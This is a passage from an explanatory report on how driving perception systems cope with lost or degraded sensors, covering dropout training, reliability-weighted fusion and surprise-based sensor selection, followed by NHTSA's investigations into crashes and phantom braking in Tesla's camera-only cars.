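Network design can make losing the lidar worse. Camera images don't directly show distance, which a detector needs to place image features on the grid, so some designs get it from the lidar. Zhang and colleagues built a detector, Grace-BEV, with one image path that uses lidar distances and another that doesn't. With the lidar switched off, the detector scored 0.0 when forced to use the first path and 31.6 when it used the second.

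Losing a camera has less effect on the average score, but it affects the detection of some objects much more than others. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of 0.4 million objects in three datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A car that loses its cameras may therefore still detect nearly every truck but miss traffic cones and drive into roadworks.

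### Blanking a sensor at random during training

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which blanks one sensor at random in some of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained with both sensors in 50% of examples, only the cameras in 25% and only the lidar in 25%. The table shows mAP.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
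| Grace-BEV (dropout after separate camera training) | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Plain dropout lowered the score by almost 11 points when both sensors worked. With lidar missing, the model reached only about a third of a camera-only detector's score. With the cameras missing, it did worse than a model trained without dropout.

Grace-BEV avoids this problem by training in three phases. First, the camera path starts from a trained camera-only detector and trains further without lidar. Next, the parts that combine the sensors train with dropout, while the networks that process each sensor stay fixed. Finally, everything trains together in very small steps. Trained all at once, the detector scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar. Without the camera phase, it scored 23.4 and 2.1. The order matters because the camera path must be able to work alone before lidar can make it unnecessary.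 Without lidar, the finished detector still scores only about the same as the camera-only detector it started from (32.8 against 32.6).

Dropout also prepares a model only for the sensor failures it simulates. When the researchers never blanked the lidar in training, Grace-BEV scored 5.2 without lidar. When they never blanked the cameras, it scored 34.8 without cameras, well below ordinary BEVFusion.

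The effect of training for sensor loss on accuracy with both sensors working varies between methods. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) kept BEVFusion's sensor networks unchanged and trained the rest on every example three times, with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. With both sensors, mAP rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4, and a second detection score fell slightly, from 70.3 to 69.7. With cameras only, mAP was 20.0. UniBEV, a detector designed for missing sensors, reached a higher mAP of 35.0 with cameras only but a lower 64.2 with both. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a detector trained with 15% dropout that kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

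These scores measure detection, and a policy that acts on its input could behave differently. The clearest evidence about how such policies act comes from robot arms. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by imitation on six tasks. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts without interruptions, but in only 2 of 30 when they blanked its vision in software at random moments. They measured which input the policy relied on most and blanked that one during training, with an added penalty for relying on a single input. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the same interruptions. A policy trained with ordinary random dropout and no penalty failed at many tasks even with vision intact.

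Dropout may also leave a policy sensitive to inputs it doesn't need. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) corrupted a robot's two wrist cameras in tasks where only the head camera was useful. Success fell from 42.3% to 15.5%, and the actions of a policy trained with random dropout deviated similarly.

### Estimating which parts of a sensor are unreliable

A blank input is easy to recognise, but a camera with a patch of mud on its lens still delivers a mostly good image. A model that can only use or ignore the whole camera must either accept the muddy part or lose the good part. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to judge each part of each sensor's input separately (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*).

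1. During training, a program damages camera frames in eight ways, including blackout, mud, flare and motion blur, and lidar scans in five, including a blocked wedge and false returns. It also stores a map M of the damage, from 0 for an untouched spot to 1 for a destroyed one.
2. One network per sensor learns perception tasks such as finding the road. For each spot it also estimates a variance, which indicates how wrong its answer there is likely to be. The target for a damaged spot is the variance of the undamaged spot times exp(αM). For most tasks α is 3, so the variance of a destroyed spot should be about 20 times as large.
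3. A local gate multiplies the features at each spot by exp(−ηV), where V is the variance and η a learned positive number. Features from spots with high variance shrink towards zero.
4. A trust value for each sensor multiplies all of its features. The two trust values add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(−gs), where g is another learned number and s is the variance below which a quarter of the sensor's spots lie.
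5. The planner combines the features and outputs four future positions of the car, with an uncertainty value that could alert a safety system.

The quarter in step 4 keeps local damage from lowering trust in the whole sensor. If mud covers half of the lens, more than a quarter of the image still has low variance, so the camera keeps its trust and the local gate handles the mud. If the whole image is too dark, s rises and trust moves to the lidar. Suppose g is 0.1 and s is 2 for both sensors, so each has a trust of 0.5. If the lidar's s rises to 22, its trust falls to 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. Because even a badly damaged sensor may show something useful, a final adjustment rescales both values to between 0.15 and 0.85, which raises the lidar's trust to 0.23.

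Training on undamaged input could shift trust towards one sensor, as in BEVFusion. A regulariser (an extra penalty in training) discourages this by adding 0.5 × (camera trust − 0.5)² to the error, but only when neither sensor is damaged. The penalty is zero at an even split and 0.08 when the camera has 90% of the trust. Training the two sensor networks separately on their own tasks and then keeping them fixed is probably a stronger protection, because neither can then rely on the other.

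The team tested the policy on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 km. For each route, they picked a type of fault at random and applied it to every frame. The driving score again combines route completion with penalties for infractions. They mainly compared the policy with TransFuser, which combines the sensors through attention but doesn't estimate their reliability.

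| Damaged sensor | Policy with only the damaged sensor | Equal weights for both sensors | TransFuser | Variance-guided policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The variance-guided policy had the highest score in all three cases, and its largest lead, 13.7 points, came when both sensors were damaged. The standard deviation between runs is 5 to 7 points, so the 8.5-point lead with damaged lidar is not much more than one standard deviation. The comparison also lacks a policy that uses only the intact sensor, which would show whether estimating reliability is better than switching the bad sensor off. The paper reports neither a driving score with undamaged sensors nor whether TransFuser also trained on damaged input. If TransFuser didn't, some of the lead may come from the variance-guided policy's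 training on such faults.

The trust values suggest that the gating doesn't explain the whole lead over TransFuser. The lead was larger with a damaged camera than with a damaged lidar, yet the gating reacted much less to camera faults. A complete loss of signal lowered the lidar's trust by 0.47, to almost zero, but the camera's by only 0.11. Even when 90% of the camera input was damaged and the lidar was intact, the camera's features had a higher average weight than the lidar's (0.38 against 0.34).

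To measure the effect of the gating, Tao and colleagues switched off parts of it in the trained policy. With about half of both inputs damaged, the planned positions were off by around 1.3 m without any gating, 0.4 m with trust values alone and 0.3 m with the full method. Part of the 1.3 m error may come from the later layers having been trained only on gated features.

A shift in the camera's colours hardly raised the variance estimate (1.1 times the normal value), though it is unclear whether that shift affects driving. When a sensor delivers nothing, the estimate can no longer show which parts are reliable, so the researchers suggest adding a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback policy.

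### Rejecting the sensor that contradicts the prediction

Tao's policy learned to recognise faults from examples. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, looked for a signal that needs no examples of faults. They used a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, here in order to train a policy by reinforcement learning. At every moment the model makes two estimates of the current state. One (p) uses only the past, and the other (q) also uses the new sensor readings. Surprise is the difference between the two, summed over all possible states z:

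surprise = Σ q(z) × ln(q(z) / p(z))

Suppose the model estimates from the past that the road is 90% likely to be clear. If a new reading lowers this to 88%, the surprise is about 0.002. If it lowers it to 5%, the surprise is about 2. In the simulators, surprise rose as the researchers added more noise to the sensors.

The policy uses surprise to choose its sensors:

1. It computes the surprise for each sensor alone, with all the others blanked.
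2. It ranks the sensors by surprise.
3. It blanks the most surprising sensor and computes the surprise of the rest together, then blanks the next one too, and so on.
4. It acts on the combination with the lowest surprise.

With seven inputs, this takes 14 computations, compared with 127 for testing every combination. The two methods performed similarly in tests. The world model is also trained with sensors randomly blanked, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

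The CARLA tests used three short tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They corrupted zero to five inputs with noise, glare, brightness changes or delayed frames, for a total of 72 combinations. In the paper's reward curves, the unmodified policy declined fastest, often to around zero or below. A policy trained with random blanking, but with no way to choose sensors, remained sensitive to glare and delay. The surprise-based policy had the highest reward overall and declined only mildly with several corrupted inputs, but under random noise it only matched a policy trained on such noise.

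These failures were milder than one might expect from the number five. At least one input always remained intact, and four of the seven inputs were top-down maps drawn by the simulator. One of these maps showed everything the simulator knew about the road and traffic, which no sensor on a real car can do. A policy that keeps this map loses little that it needs when its camera and lidar fail.

Choosing the least surprising combination also has a general weakness, because faults aren't the only surprising events. If a pedestrian steps out and only the camera shows it, the camera contradicts the prediction and the other sensors don't, so the method could blank the camera when it is needed most. Conversely, a delayed image can look normal, and delay was the fault that worsened every policy's performance.

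For a car with a single camera, the researchers tested a variant that ignores suspicious frames and drives on the model's predictions until the images look normal again. On the four-lane road, with three quarters of the frames corrupted, they also compared recognising bad frames by surprise with using a classifier trained to recognise random noise. With random noise, the classifier earned a reward of 572 and surprise earned 242. With brightness changes and glare, the classifier earned −466 and −578, while surprise earned 72 and 100. The spreads are large, but the pattern fits the dropout results, where training on one kind of fault protects well against that kind and can fail badly on others.

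### One camera fewer, or the same cameras elsewhere

Cars usually have several cameras with overlapping views, so losing one should do less harm than losing all of them. In *Lagrange*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on nuScenes. Their planner uses a vision-language model to describe each detected object, computes from these descriptions how hazardous each point on the road is, and searches for a smooth path through low-hazard points. The table shows the collision rate in per cent.

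| Planner | Intact input | 10% visual noise | One camera missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| SparseDrive | 0.28 | 1.12 | 2.30 |
| Lagrange | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Losing one camera more than doubled Lagrange's collision rate and multiplied SparseDrive's by eight. Ji and colleagues attribute Lagrange's smaller increase to the overlapping camera views and to greater reliance on the car's own motion when a camera drops out. The second explanation is a reason for doubt on nuScenes, where planners can score well from ego status alone. A low collision rate with a missing camera may therefore mean only that the planner wasn't using its cameras much. The test was open-loop, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

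Moving the cameras can harm performance more than removing one. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, found that detectors typically lose accuracy when they are transferred between the camera layouts of a subcompact car and an SUV. Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024), in *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested four positions of three cameras and a lidar with TransFuser in CARLA. Every driving measure fell when the training and testing positions differed, but training on a mix of positions significantly improved the infraction score.

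Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) report planners' average displacement errors on nuScenes, in metres, in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*. Software redrew the test images as they would look from other camera positions.

| Planner | Original position | Tilted by 10° | Raised by 1 m | Lowered by 0.7 m | Shifted lengthways by 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
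| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with added depth features | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| VR-Drive (trained on many viewpoints) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

World4Drive was the most accurate camera-based planner in this table with the cameras in their original position and the least accurate after they were shifted by one metre. The error of VR-Drive, which also trained on artificial images from random viewpoints, never exceeded 0.72 m. The added depth features, which come from a large pretrained model, helped against changes in height but hardly helped against the lengthways shift. Moving the cameras does not affect AD-MLP, because its only input is 21 numbers and it uses no camera images.

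The planner computes each pixel's position in space from the known mounting of the cameras. To find the cause of the 6.61 m error, the researchers gave it the new images with the old mounting positions, and the error fell to 0.51 m, almost the original value. Most of the error therefore came from the new positions, even though they were correct, rather than from the new images. The cameras had never moved in training, so the network had learned to depend on one fixed pattern of positions. Varying the camera layout in training breaks this dependence, much as randomizing a shortcut cue does.

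### Training with a sensor that the car lacks

Cross-sensor distillation lets a developer use recordings from cars with lidar to train a system for cars without it. A teacher network first learns the task with lidar. A student network is then trained on camera images of the same scenes to match both the correct answers and the teacher's internal features. Only the student runs in the finished car. The teacher's features cover far more of the scene than the labelled objects do, which can help the student learn, for instance, how an object's size in the image relates to its distance. MonoDistill, which Zhang and colleagues mention, applies this method to a single-camera detector.

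*FuseAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to sensors that may go missing. During training, one sensor is hidden and the network learns to predict its features from the others, with targets from a teacher that receives all the sensors. The method was tested on segmentation, which means labelling every part of an image as road, car and so on, and scored out of 100 by how much the predicted and true areas overlap. The full method scored up to 11.25 points higher than the best earlier methods with sensors missing, and up to 3.01 points higher with all sensors present. It has other components too, so the prediction step accounts for only part of these gains.

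Distillation can't give the student information that its own sensors don't capture, so a camera-only student still has to guess in glare. The teacher can also do harm by reacting to things the student can't see. *LEAD* (2025) describes this problem in CARLA, where the expert driver is a program that knows the position of every vehicle. When the expert brakes for a car hidden behind another, a student that learns from sensor data can link the braking only to something else in view. *LEAD* limited what the expert could know, which made its demonstrations easier to learn from. Together with other changes, this produced the best closed-loop results in CARLA at the time. A lidar teacher could cause the same problem in fog, where it may detect a car that the camera doesn't show.

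### Simulated faults and a sensor that still works

In all the tests of lost or damaged sensors in this section, software removed or corrupted the data. Even Shikada's real robots had working cameras, and the program discarded their images. Most of the faults were types the developers had chosen in advance. Tao and colleagues drew the faults in their driving tests from the same 13 types they used in training, although some were more severe. They note that real faults may differ in texture, duration and spatial pattern. They also kept each fault constant for a whole route, so the car never lost a sensor halfway through a drive.

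Most tests left at least one sensor working, which assumes that sensors fail separately. Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail for one minute in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both are out for one minute in a million. If a tenth of the camera's failures come from weather that also disables the lidar, both are out for one minute in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

In Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, which were also simulated, snow covered the camera images, removed lidar points and added false ones. At the most severe of five levels, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 0.5 and Grace-BEV's from 68.3 to 2.5. The camera path that had kept Grace-BEV working when only the lidar failed was almost no help, because the snow obscured the camera images too.

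## Tesla's removal of radar and the crashes in glare, fog and dust

Researchers mostly simulate the loss of a sensor, but Tesla permanently removed two kinds of sensor from its production cars. Since then, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has investigated Teslas that braked for no visible reason and Teslas that crashed in glare, fog or dust. The regulator's documents show fairly well how a camera-only system fails in poor visibility, but they provide much less evidence about whether radar would have prevented the crashes.

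### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

In May 2021, Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, starting with that month's deliveries. Until then the cars had combined radar with eight cameras, according to Claims Journal (2021). Tesla calls the camera-based replacement Tesla Vision. At first, Tesla limited automatic steering in these cars to 75 mph (about 120 km/h) and increased their minimum following distance. Model S and Model X cars for North America lost their radar in mid-February 2022, as Motor Authority reported.

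In October 2022, Tesla announced that it would also remove the ultrasonic sensors, which measure the distance to nearby objects with sound. It replaced them with a network that estimates from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The network could not yet support every feature, so parking alerts, automatic parking and remote manoeuvring by phone were temporarily limited or unavailable in new cars. Tesla also said that Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar had kept or improved their active safety ratings in the US and Europe. It said these cars were better at emergency braking for pedestrians than cars with radar, but gave no results for fog or glare.

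Tesla also used a software update to turn off radar in cars that already had it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and sent its workshops instructions for disconnecting the front radar.

In April 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called radar one of the last "crutches". As part of his case against it, he wrote in a post quoted by Jalopnik that vision had become "so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares useful information with random disturbance. Radar could have made Tesla's network worse on average, just as de Haan and colleagues' policies did worse with more information. But any such average mostly reflects clear weather, so Musk's claim could be true even if radar was the better sensor in glare. The claim is also more about training than about hardware. Grace-BEV's developers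 avoided a similar problem by first training the camera path without lidar, then combining the two.

Musk also argues that sensors can disagree, and that the resulting ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on a single sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated from public information. Disagreement is a real difficulty, because when radar reports an object where the cameras show an empty road, the car should brake if glare has blinded the cameras but keep driving if the radar is mistaken.

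However, disagreement between sensors is also evidence that one of them has failed. In the earlier made-up example, the camera and radar would conflict in 26% of situations in clear air and 50% in glare, so a system that counted conflicts over a few seconds could notice the change. A system with only cameras has to recognise glare from images that the glare has degraded.

Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. Human driving shows that vision can be enough to drive about as well as people do, but people usually notice when they can't see. A driver facing a low sun slows down, lowers the visor or follows the lane markings at the side of the road. A camera-only car can match this only if it detects when its view is poor and adjusts its driving.

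When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a system meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. It sent this system to new and existing cars in a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). When the system gives a warning, the driver in effect replaces the radar.

### Cars that braked for no visible reason

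Sudden braking was the first problem to attract the regulator's attention. NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 on February 16, 2022. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, an estimated 416,000 vehicles. Owners often called the problem phantom braking. With adaptive cruise control or another assistance feature on, the car slowed sharply at highway speed without warning, sometimes repeatedly on the same drive.

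NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) describes a typical event in which the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The deceleration could therefore range from about 1.5 m/s², which is moderate braking, to nearly 9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could have caused the braking, and many described sunny conditions and shadows on the road. Radar doesn't register shadows, so these reports fit a camera error. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

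The closing document contains the clearest official link between phantom braking and the missing radar. Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But complaints to NHTSA also rose and fell with publicity from a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports. Owners who have just read about phantom braking are more likely to report it, so the number of complaints doesn't depend only on how often it happens.

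Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The rate fell more steeply than a comparison with the roughly 300 initial complaints suggests, because most of those came within about seven weeks. By NHTSA's later count, the running total rose by 215, from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 on February 16, 2022.

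Reports of phantom braking nearly stopped while the cars still had no working radar, so the lack of radar didn't make phantom braking inevitable, and software seems to have fixed most of it. This does not establish that removing radar was harmless, because the investigation covered only two model years, and owners may get used to a fault or stop reporting it. NHTSA's closing count was 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, of which only 1,182 came from complaints to the agency.

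Reducing false alarms can also make a system miss more hazards. Suppose a car brakes whenever its software is at least 30% sure of an obstacle. Shadows that score 40% cause phantom braking, and raising the threshold to 60% stops it. But the car would then also ignore a real vehicle that scores 50% in a dust cloud. No public evidence shows that Tesla accepted more missed hazards to reduce phantom braking. NHTSA treats this as a possibility and has since asked Tesla which changes reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether they caused the system to miss more hazards.

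Tesla dropped radar partway through the 2021 model year, so the investigation probably covered some cars delivered with radar and many delivered without it, and a direct comparison might have been possible. Complaint rates for the two groups, before Tesla turned the remaining radars off, would have shown much more than the timing of complaints, but NHTSA's summary doesn't give them. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency on October 4, 2024 to keep parts of the company's final answers in the case secret.

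NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

### Crashes in poor visibility

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report crashes involving such systems. Tesla reported this crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

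In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, after finding four reports of Teslas that had crashed with FSD on in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
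|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | The system's controls don't react appropriately to poor visibility | Degradation detection doesn't recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately |

As NHTSA's investigation grew, the alleged problem narrowed to whether the system detects when its cameras have poor visibility and warns the driver in time. The agency is not examining whether a car ought to have radar, so Tesla could conceivably satisfy it with better warnings, or by making FSD unavailable in fog, without putting radar back.

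In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning helps the driver little. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second and needs 55 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). Suppose that glare hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away. If the software starts braking after half a second, the car still hits the vehicle at about 40 km/h. If the software only warns the driver, who takes a second and a half to brake, the car hits it at about 80 km/h. To stop in time, the driver needs the warning at least 97 metres before the vehicle, when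 the cameras can't yet see it. The system must therefore react to the glare itself, before the cameras detect an obstacle.

Tesla concluded that its updated degradation detection may have affected the outcomes of three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

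An engineering analysis can lead to a recall. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to hand over

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla the 24 requests listed in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One of them, covered in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments connected with the document, which it considers relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, and its title doesn't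 show what Tesla tested or concluded.

Other requests would produce evidence that could be more informative than the document.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and comparisons between versions or configurations | Whether the system as a whole got worse without radar |
| The greatest distance at which each sensor used since 2020 detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether radar could have picked up vehicles that the cameras missed |
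| The time from the first sign of poor visibility to its recognition, to an alert and to FSD switching off | Whether drivers had enough time to react |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software | How often the software overlooks dangerous conditions |
| Miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024 | How often cars crash per mile with FSD on |

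The detection distances would help answer the physical question. In the example above, an undamaged radar signal that showed the stopped vehicle from 150 metres would leave time to stop, while cameras that showed it from 60 metres would not. NHTSA asked separately for the distance at which a sensor can classify an object and for how accurately it measures relative speed. A radar that detected something 150 metres ahead but couldn't distinguish a stopped car from a road sign would be much less useful, because braking for every such signal would cause phantom braking.

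The tests from before and after 2021 would show whether Tesla's software used the radar's measurements. The results would need careful interpretation, because Tesla also changed its networks, training data and computers in those years. A camera-only system from 2026 could easily outperform a system with radar from 2020 even if radar is useful. The most informative test would compare versions of the same age, with and without radar, in the same fog. If the version with radar stopped earlier and rarely braked without cause, Tesla would have removed a signal that its cars needed. If it stopped no earlier, or braked falsely much more often, the result would support Musk's argument about noise.

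A 2024 update changed the message warning that FSD was degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have made the change because too many alarms were false. If visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also reacts to 1% of the harmless ones, about eleven of every twelve alerts are false. Drivers learn to ignore such alerts, but a quieter signal is also easier to overlook. NHTSA has requested the numbers of correct and false alarms, which would show how good the detector is, and studies of how the change affected drivers.

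Tesla had to answer by August 12, 2026, and NHTSA can impose penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation, to a maximum of about $139 million, if a company fails to respond. On August 6, the agency extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the tests before and after 2021, and photon counting, Tesla's remedy for glare. Tesla needed more time to find and compile the material, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The deadline for the detection distances did not change. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. An article by 试驾备忘录 dated December 5, 2026, mentions neither an answer nor a decision by the agency.

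### Photon counting, newer software and safety figures

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is a method it calls direct photon counting, which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the resulting loss of camera performance. The name suggests that the network receives the camera chip's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which might preserve detail in very bright areas. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and the car hardware and software versions that use the method. It has also asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

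Even if photon counting works as Tesla says, it addresses only one of the three conditions. In glare, light from the car ahead may still reach the camera, mixed with a much stronger light, and better processing can sometimes separate the two. In thick fog or dust, droplets or particles scatter much of that light before it reaches the camera. Software can't recover the lost light, so it can only make the car slow down or hand control to the driver.

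Tesla has also changed how the car drives in bad weather. According to 试驾备忘录, FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts speed better in such conditions, and Musk publicly endorsed its performance after an owner described using it in fog. Slowing down is the right response in principle, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 60 km/h, the car in the example above would need about 20 metres to brake, or 28 metres including the software's half-second reaction, and could stop well before an obstacle 60 metres away. However, one owner's favourable account can't show how often the software fails to recognise fog, and the nine crashes happened with older versions.

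Tesla has also made broader claims. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote on its X account that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe such statements are less likely to be ready when a warning comes late.

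Tesla's safety figures compare FSD with human driving. The company's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer", and Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed several faults in the comparison, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category. If airbags deploy in 40% of tow-away crashes, a car of average safety would seem to have 60% fewer crashes. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars of any make tend to have better safety features.

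Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before the impact but can't avoid it, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. Tesla also relies on data that cars transmit automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may be missing from Tesla's figures.

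Even a perfectly measured average crash rate would be a poor guide to how a system performs in fog. If 2% of driving takes place in poor visibility and a system crashes ten times as often there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate is only 18% higher than it would be without that weakness. Good performance in clear weather could easily hide the difference.

### What the public record can't show

The most useful comparison would be between similar cars that do and don't use radar. Tesla made this impossible by leaving radar out of new cars and turning it off in older ones. If it had left radar on in a random share of the older cars, the two groups would have had similar drivers, driven on similar roads, and differed mainly in whether they used radar.

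Nine crashes are too few for a precise estimate, since that count is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere between about four and 17. If an equally large fleet with radar had had five such crashes in the same period, the difference could easily be due to chance. NHTSA's figures also don't include distance driven, because the Standing General Order doesn't require manufacturers to report it. Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would require the distance driven with FSD on in glare, fog and dust, but NHTSA asked only for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model.

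The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA noted numerous Tesla crash reports filed several months or more after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Reporting problems could also affect comparisons with other manufacturers, whose systems may record crashes more or less completely than Tesla's.

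Outsiders can't check much of what NHTSA has received. On December 18, 2024, Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first answers in the visibility investigation confidential "in perpetuity". In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology and that others could use it to smear the brand. A later Tesla answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

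The two senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reported crashes. The Washington Post sued for such records. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash descriptions and its hardware and software versions could stay confidential. The judge found that NHTSA hadn't justified withholding data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Without the crash descriptions and software versions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a newer version has the same weakness as an older one.

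It can also be hard to establish whether FSD was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said FSD was on and he had been asleep. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not confirmed his account or established that poor visibility played a part. If his account is true, a visibility warning could have helped only by waking him.

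### Waymo's smaller sensor set

Waymo has also cut the number of sensors on its cars, but it kept cameras, lidar and radar. Its current set has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. The previous generation had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars.

Tesla removed radar, while Waymo reduced its number of cameras. When two cameras cover the same area, the second mostly repeats what the first one records, and fog impairs both at once. Removing one therefore loses little information if the other has enough resolution and range. Radar adds little detail to what a good camera records in clear air, but it can still measure distance and speed when the camera can't. A developer who judged sensors only by how much they improve the average score might keep extra cameras and drop the radar, even though the radar would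 help more in fog.

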